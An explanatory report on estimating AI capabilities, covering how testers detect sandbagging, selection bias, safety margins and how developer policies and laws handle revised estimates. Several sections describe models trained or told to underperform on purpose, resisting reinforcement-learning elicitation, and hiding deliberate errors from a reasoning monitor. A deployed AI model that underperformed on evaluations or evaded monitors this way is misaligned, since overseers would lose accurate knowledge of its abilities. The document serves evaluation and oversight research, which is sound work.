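Fine-tuning is better for measuring capability than for proving sandbagging, because it also raised harmless models' scores by as much as 10 points on ordinary tests. Oak gained 35 points from fine-tuning but only 13 from its password, so most of the fine-tuning gain can't have come from undoing the sandbagging. Someone investigating whether Oak was sandbagging would need to separate these effects, but this isn't necessary for estimating what Oak could do after light training.

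Finding two out of two sandbaggers is weak evidence of a low miss rate. A method that misses 78% of sandbaggers would still find both about 5% of the time. Testers would need to find 14 known sandbaggers in a row to establish with 95% confidence that a method misses fewer than 20%. Taylor and colleagues also say that their ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few for statistical guarantees.

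### When training gives a reliable upper limit

Developers would like to fine-tune a model on a dangerous task, measure its performance and treat that as the most the model could do in use. For this to work, the model must also sandbag on the training tasks, because otherwise training has nothing to correct. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and training on one usually improved its performance on others. Taylor and colleagues found that such transfer was ineffective against selective sandbagging. A tester who trains a model on five dangerous tasks and measures it on five others could therefore miss sandbagging that is limited to one task.

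The training must also reward the model's best work. People can't demonstrate a solution beyond their ability, and graders can't reward one they don't recognise as better. The locked models trained on Llama's answers had this problem on a small scale. The problem becomes more serious as models become more capable than the experts who write the examples.

Training that penalises underperformance may not remove it. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform on chosen tasks, then tried to recover the ability with reinforcement learning. One model normally passed about 65% of the tests on a programming benchmark, but only about 20% when the task contained a sign of a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning restored the ability if the first training had been light, but not if it had been thorough, because the model then avoided good answers so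 consistently that there was almost nothing to reinforce.

Fine-tuning on good answers from a smaller model restored the larger model's performance within about 100 training steps. Jang and colleagues describe this as a basic check, because good answers may not be available for the abilities that most concern evaluators. Failure to elicit an ability through reinforcement learning is therefore much weaker evidence that a model lacks it than failure through fine-tuning on good examples.

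In all these experiments, researchers trained the models to underperform. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* doubts that the password-locked models understood what they were doing. A model that sandbags to protect its own goals might be harder to correct, or its written reasoning might reveal the sandbagging. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models needed two to four times as many examples if they had learned the password rule from the start of training instead of through later fine-tuning. The measured miss rates may therefore be too low for hidden abilities that arise in ordinary training.

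### Can testers detect sandbagging directly?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. When told to underperform, both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol reduced their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. A separate model monitored their written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When the models were also told to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

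OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging by Astra. The experiment means that a lack of suspicious signs in Astra's reasoning is weak evidence that it isn't sandbagging. It doesn't prove that Astra did worse than it could have in its actual capability tests, where nobody had told it to underperform.

Psychologists test for faked memory loss by checking whether a person scores below chance, and researchers have tried the same idea on models. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right. A score of 10 would be very unlikely by chance, so the person probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A model that always picks the second option gets about a quarter of the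 questions right if the correct answers are evenly spread, so its score looks like honest guessing.

Another approach changes the model's internal activity while it answers. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) replaces a small part of that activity with values from an honest version of the model. This recovered about as much hidden capability as fine-tuning did, without any training. Outside an experiment, however, testers usually don't have a version they know is honest.

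### The best of many setups

Testers can also make the opposite error and overestimate a model, by reporting the best of many setups tried on the same tasks. For K equally good setups with independent results on n tasks, the average inflation is roughly

E(K) × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is now the true success rate and E(K) is the average highest value among K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.16 for 5 setups, 1.54 for 10 and 2.25 for 50. At a true success rate of 50%, this gives the following inflation in percentage points.

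| Setups tried | 25 tasks | 100 tasks | 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.6 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 5.6 |

The real inflation is usually smaller, because different setups tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

Taylor and colleagues' experiment is open to this bias. They trained each model repeatedly on its one example and kept the version that had improved most on the evaluation itself. On a test of 100 questions, choosing the best of ten equally good versions could add nearly 8 points, which is close to the harmless models' 10-point gains but far too little to explain Oak's 35-point gain.

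Selecting questions can have a similar effect. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test of whether a model underperforms when it believes a harmless exam measures a dangerous ability. The test uses only questions that the same model answered correctly under ordinary conditions. Suppose the model gets each question right 70% of the time. It scored 100% on the selected questions by definition, but it would average 70% on a second attempt even without sandbagging. A fair test would compare the model's score with its score on a second ordinary run of those questions.

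Greenblatt and colleagues avoided selection bias by using 30% of their problems for elicitation and a separate 20% for measuring the results. The two sets have to stay separate after scoring, because a tester who adjusts the prompt after seeing the final score is using the test tasks for development.

With few tasks, the separate test set may be too small to be useful. Twenty tasks give a standard error of about 11 percentage points at a 50% success rate. Testers can instead choose a setup using all but one family of tasks, measure it on the family left out, and repeat this for each family. This uses every task for measurement without using it to choose the setup it tests.

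Selection bias affects the predicted success rate on new tasks, but a valid success counts regardless. If one of 50 scaffolds lets a model break into a network, the model has still broken in. Multiple-choice questions are different because 50 independent guesses among four options will almost certainly include the right one.

### Estimating old and new models together

Suppose an old model scored 30% with last year's scaffold and a new model scores 50% with this year's. If the old model would score 42% with the new scaffold, the new model is ahead by 8 points, not 20. Evaluators who tested only the new model with the new scaffold would credit the model with the 12 points that came from the scaffold.

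OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with Astra's, because policies, graders and datasets change. The scores listed beside Astra's for older models may also come from later versions of those models than the ones tested at launch. Errors can distort a comparison too. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the test.

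If an old model is no longer available, testers can run other models with both the old and new methods and use the difference to adjust its score. This adjustment is uncertain, since METR's update raised some models' time horizons and lowered others'. Models similar in ability to the missing one are the best guide. If there are none, keeping the old figure and labeling it with the method used is safer than publishing an adjusted score that looks like a measurement.

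Testers should also change one thing at a time for at least a few models, as METR did with its new tasks and software.

### Predicting expensive results from cheap ones

Few testers can run every model at the largest token budget, but they can run a few models at that budget and check whether smaller runs would have predicted the results. For example, a tester with scores at 5, 10, 20 and 40 million tokens can set aside the 40-million score and predict it from the other three. If the prediction is badly wrong after one doubling of the budget, it would be unwise to extrapolate over five more doublings.

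This doesn't work if the cheap runs contain no successes. After 20 failures in 20 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a 1% rate takes about 300 failures in a row, and even 1% could be enough for an attacker who can make many attempts.

Partial progress can give an earlier warning. The Last Ones has 32 steps, so a model that usually reaches step 25 is probably closer to finishing than one that stops at step 5. But a single step the model can't do would block it whatever the budget, and a new tool that solves that step could suddenly let it finish. A prediction from partial progress should therefore identify where attempts stop and why.

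### Safety margins

OpenAI describes Astra's capability scores as a lower bound. For the biology tests, it also calculates a higher, adjusted score that counts refusals as successes. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra's ordinary score was 63.3% and its adjusted score was 90%. OpenAI's threshold for concern was 80%.

These percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or incomplete answers, and 6 wrong ones. If Astra had done as well on the 16 as on the other 44, it would have scored 86%, which is also above the threshold. OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound, but that is true only for the setup tested, because better elicitation might also turn some of the six wrong answers into right ones.

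A safety margin requires a developer to act before the measured score reaches the level considered dangerous. METR (2024) recommended a margin to allow for improvements after a test. The developer might improve the model before testing it again, or malicious outsiders might, particularly if they steal the model.

Suppose a developer considers a time horizon of 40 hours dangerous and tests its models every six months. If its models keep pace with METR's doubling time of 131 days, the horizon could grow 2.6-fold between tests, so the developer should act when it measures a horizon of about 15 hours. If better elicitation could also double the measured horizon, it should act at just under 8 hours. If elicitation could instead multiply the horizon by seven, as AISI's larger token budget did at the frontier, it should act at about 2 hours.

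Critics can fairly call such margins arbitrary. In this example, the evidence doesn't settle whether 2 hours or 15 is the right limit, and the choice could decide whether a company may release a product. Written rules often don't specify the margin. METR (2025) asks for "appropriate safety margins" in its sample safety framework, and Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* criticized the EU's draft code for AI developers for using "appropriate" 107 times in its safety section. Cautious assumptions can also add up if a tester counts refusals as successes, uses the top of the confidence interval and then adds a margin for poor elicitation.

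But having no margin is also a choice, and it assumes that the testers found everything the model can do. GPT-4 Turbo's first buffer-overflow score shows how wrong that assumption can be. A margin is less arbitrary, and others can check it, if the developer sets it before the test and derives it from stated figures, such as the time until the next test and the gains from re-testing earlier models. If scores from later tests of the same models exceed the margin much more often than the developer predicted, the margin was too small.

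The threshold for adding safeguards also depends on the loss from each kind of mistake. Let C be the loss from adding unnecessary safeguards and L the loss from leaving a dangerous model without them. Adding safeguards is worthwhile when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds C/(C + L). If L is nine times C, the threshold is 10%. In the earlier example, a model that failed a test with a 20% miss rate had an 8% chance of having the capability, so it would need no extra safeguards. Once the miss rate turns out to be 60%, that chance rises to 20%, and the developer should add safeguards without waiting for a re-test.

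## What developers and governments require when an estimate changes

Most company policies and laws require a new assessment when a developer releases a new model or changes an old one. They are much less clear about whether an unchanged model needs reassessment when someone learns to use it better, although many of the largest revisions happened for this reason. The EU's code of practice for AI developers covers this case most directly, but it sets no specific deadline for reassessing the model.

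### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's publicly available models and gives the evidence about their abilities and the safeguards in place. Anthropic therefore has to reconsider each of these models at least twice a year, but it can rely on old test results.

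Anthropic's policy requires an extra analysis between reports when the company publicly releases a significantly more capable model, or when it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed. In the second case, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis. Better elicitation of a model that is already public doesn't require one. None of the policy's four capability thresholds is specifically about hacking, so AISI's revisions wouldn't have moved a model past any of them.

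Earlier versions had a more direct trigger. The 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for more efficient methods) or six months of accumulated "post-training enhancements", a term that usually includes better prompts, tools and scaffolds. The first version, from 2023, set the interval at three months. The current policy has neither rule.

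In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) records that it finished one round of tests under the three-month interval three days late. It also records that some of its tests lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, which researchers had published more than two years earlier. Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had hidden much ability, and extended the interval to six months to give its teams time for better elicitation.

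The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

Under version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, crossing a capability threshold no longer automatically leads to stronger safeguards. If Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place at once, version 2.2 required it to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and doesn't commit Anthropic to meeting the industry standard alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while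 others continued, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about this is better than making a commitment the company wouldn't keep. But GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

A threshold can also be met without any model's score changing. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI doing the research, and the company can count a doubling that it expects but has not yet seen. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic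 had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Anthropic's policy automatically requires outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model past this threshold, but a finding about the company's future progress may not count as a finding about any model it has released. In other cases, Anthropic has to arrange a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one.

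Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that safety and security measures could keep up. The policy allows such a pause but doesn't require one in these circumstances unless Anthropic has a clear lead or its competitors have stronger safeguards.

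### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound. The company promises to follow improvements in elicitation and reassess its evaluations "as needed". The specific triggers are new frontier models, much more capable agents, unexpectedly large gains from minor updates, and significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as new features or public weights. They don't include a new scaffold built by someone outside OpenAI. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, also called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, but the 2025 version contains no such figure.

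OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, reviews the results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified safeguards that are strong enough.

Astra was the first real test of the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that the unreleased model might have reached that level for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and kept many Astra training and testing jobs paused until they met stricter security rules. Others continued under those rules. The monitoring required about 20% as much computing as the work it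 monitored. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* changed the assessment from "might reach" the Critical level to "meets" it.

OpenAI thus added safeguards while the estimate was still uncertain, which is the purpose of a margin for error. But the framework never defined the Critical standard, so outsiders can't check whether the August rules were enough to let development continue. OpenAI has said it will revise the framework.

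Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has moved in the same direction as Anthropic's policy. In the first version, from 2024, the company aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In later versions, it commits to regular testing without a fixed interval. The company sets an "alert threshold" below the dangerous level, meant to give warning before a model reaches it. Before general release of a model that has reached the dangerous level, an internal governance body must accept a written argument that the remaining risk is tolerable. The framework provides for updating that argument after release but sets no deadline.

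### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Developers can show that they are doing so by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025.

The code requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods, match what realistic misusers could get out of the model, and give it tools like those it will have when deployed. They must also guard against models that underperform on purpose. Because the state of the art improves, a test that met this standard in June may no longer meet it in December.

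Before release, the developer gives the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation no longer holds. The code's examples include access to new tools, more computing power at the time of use, and developments that materially improve evaluation methods or cast doubt on the original tests. The developer may therefore have to update the report when someone outside the company builds a better scaffold, even if the developer has changed nothing.

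The deadline for updating a model's report depends on why the update is needed. If the developer is deliberately changing the model, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. Otherwise it has a "reasonable" time to update the report, and then five business days to give the AI Office the confirmed version. The developer must also update the report for each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's abilities haven't changed, the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month, or the model is at least as safe as one already assessed.

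The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, May 2026) explains how OpenAI applies these rules. It repeats the general test for an update, but its examples are further training, riskier uses of the model and serious incidents, not better evaluation methods. The examples aren't exhaustive, and OpenAI may run quick tests whenever it has reason to believe that a model's risks have changed. Still, "may" leaves OpenAI too much discretion when someone has already demonstrated a higher score.

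Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a developer to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, doesn't generally require developers to publish revised capability estimates. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a higher test score alone doesn't count as an incident.

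The law also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a promise in a framework to re-test becomes enforceable, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Another provision forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that kept advertising a reassuring estimate after learning it was wrong would be taking a legal risk, even though it might have no duty to announce the new one.

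New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows the California law but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. As of December 2026 it is not yet in force, but it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

### A new scaffold six months after release

Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 June that scores 55% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. The developer considers a score of 80% dangerous because a model at that level could help a beginner make a known biological weapon. On 1 December, an outside team publishes a scaffold that raises the model's score to 85% by letting it search scientific papers and check its own answers.

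The developer should first read the transcripts to check that the model didn't find the answers online. If the result is valid, the duties differ considerably.

| Rules | Is an outsider's scaffold a trigger? | Deadline | Must safeguards change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No, but the next Risk Report must cover the model | Six months after the last report | Not automatically |
| OpenAI | Only through the promise to reassess evaluations as needed | None | The rule applies before release, with no stated procedure for recalling a model |
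| Google DeepMind | Only through regular testing | None | Possibly, after an internal review |
| EU code | Yes, if the case for accepting the risks no longer holds | "Reasonable" time, then five business days | Yes, if the risks are no longer acceptable |
| California | No | None | Only if the developer's own framework requires it |

If Anthropic had made this model and published its last Risk Report on 1 November, the next one might not appear until 1 May, five months after the new scaffold. Anthropic could act sooner, and its current plan already includes strong safeguards for models that help with known biological weapons. OpenAI's framework also doesn't prevent an immediate response.

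The developer has more duties if it adds the scaffold to its own product. A significant new feature can trigger testing under OpenAI's framework, and the EU code would require an updated assessment before the feature became available. In California, any added duties would depend on whether the change amounted to a substantially modified model. The model's ability would be the same whoever added the scaffold, so the difference is hard to justify on safety grounds. It makes more sense as a division of responsibility, since a developer knows what it is about to release but can't know every scaffold that other people write.

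### Models whose weights are public

A company that runs a model on its own computers can respond within hours. It can block requests about dangerous laboratory work, restrict the scaffold to approved users or withdraw the model. It can also search its records for people who have already misused the model.

None of this works reliably once the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public. The developer can delete the download page, but not the copies on other people's computers. Users can also remove the model's refusals by training it further. An EU recall could stop official distribution and pressure companies that host the model, but it couldn't remove private copies.

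Most of the protection therefore has to come before release. OpenAI's framework calls for fine-tuning during tests if the company plans to release the weights, because attackers will be able to fine-tune the model too. But testers can't use today's fine-tuning methods to measure how much next year's scaffold will improve the model, so a developer needs a larger safety margin for a model it can't take back.

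If a later test still shows that a public model is dangerous, governments have to protect the likely targets instead. In the laboratory example, they could ask companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders more carefully. An upward revision for a closed model can give governments some warning before open-weight models catch up. The best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on AISI's hacking tasks, though the lag may be different in biology.

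### How to publish a correction

A useful correction leaves the old figure visible and gives the new one, the date and the reason for the change. When METR corrected its statistical mistake in March 2026, for example, readers needed to know that Claude Opus 4.6's test results had not changed. Otherwise they might have thought the model had failed tasks it previously passed.

Anthropic's system cards have dated change logs, and the company keeps old versions of its scaling policy online, some with the changes marked. OpenAI promises in its governance framework to publish a log of material changes to the framework within 30 days. The EU code requires updated Model Reports to have version numbers and an explanation of each change. Developers send these reports to the AI Office but have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. The regulator may therefore know about a revision when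 researchers and customers don't.

Changes to a threshold need to be reported separately from the evidence about models. Otherwise, readers told only that a model is "below the threshold" can't tell whether the model did worse or the threshold changed. Anthropic changed its definition of the research-automation threshold in April and again in July 2026, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a separate section on such changes.

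Task suites need version numbers for the same reason. FrontierMath scores from before and after June 2026 come from different sets of questions. Token budgets matter just as much, but McFadyen and colleagues found none stated in most of the published sources they checked.

Proposed reporting standards address some of these gaps. NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, recommends sharing the details of a test and limiting claims to what the results support. Under STREAM, a 2025 proposal for chemical and biological tests, developers would report the model version and how they elicited its abilities. Zhang and colleagues want the scaffold disclosed in every comparison of agents. Developers can ignore these recommendations without penalty unless a law or their own framework makes them binding.

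Outside testers need permission to publish what they find. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangements include rules on publication and resolving disputes. Some delay is reasonable if a finding would help attackers, but a company shouldn't be able to suppress an estimate just because it is higher than its own.

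### How often to re-test

Running the tests again is cheap for a large company. At about $3,550 per model for a set of hacking tests like AISI's, testing ten models every month would cost $426,000 a year. Expert time is scarcer, and experts are needed to improve the scaffold, read the transcripts and investigate odd results. Repeating the tests with last year's scaffold saves that time but would probably miss the abilities that better elicitation reveals.

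More frequent tests shorten the delay. If improvements in elicitation arrive at random times, testing every six months detects them after three months on average, and testing monthly detects them after about two weeks.

Frequent tests also produce more false alarms. Suppose a model is below a threshold, but each test has a 5% chance of wrongly placing it above. Over twelve independent monthly tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). If the developer counts a crossing only when a second independent run confirms it, the probability falls to about 3%. But requiring confirmation also makes real crossings easier to miss. If each run detects a dangerous model 80% of the time, both will detect it only 64% of the time. The developer should therefore take precautions after the first alarm and use the second run to decide whether to keep them.

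Publishing every small change in an estimate would confuse readers, who might mistake noise for progress. A developer could instead publish a revision when the change affects a safeguard, a ranking or one of the developer's public claims, and release the remaining results once or twice a year.

A fixed schedule works best alongside tests triggered by events. When someone publishes a much better scaffold, a developer could try it first on a few released models of different strengths, then test the rest if those scores rise substantially. The schedule would catch improvements too gradual to trigger a test. For models with public weights, somebody has to keep testing for as long as people use them, which may be long after the developer has lost interest or gone out of business. A government institute such as AISI is better placed than the developer to do that work.
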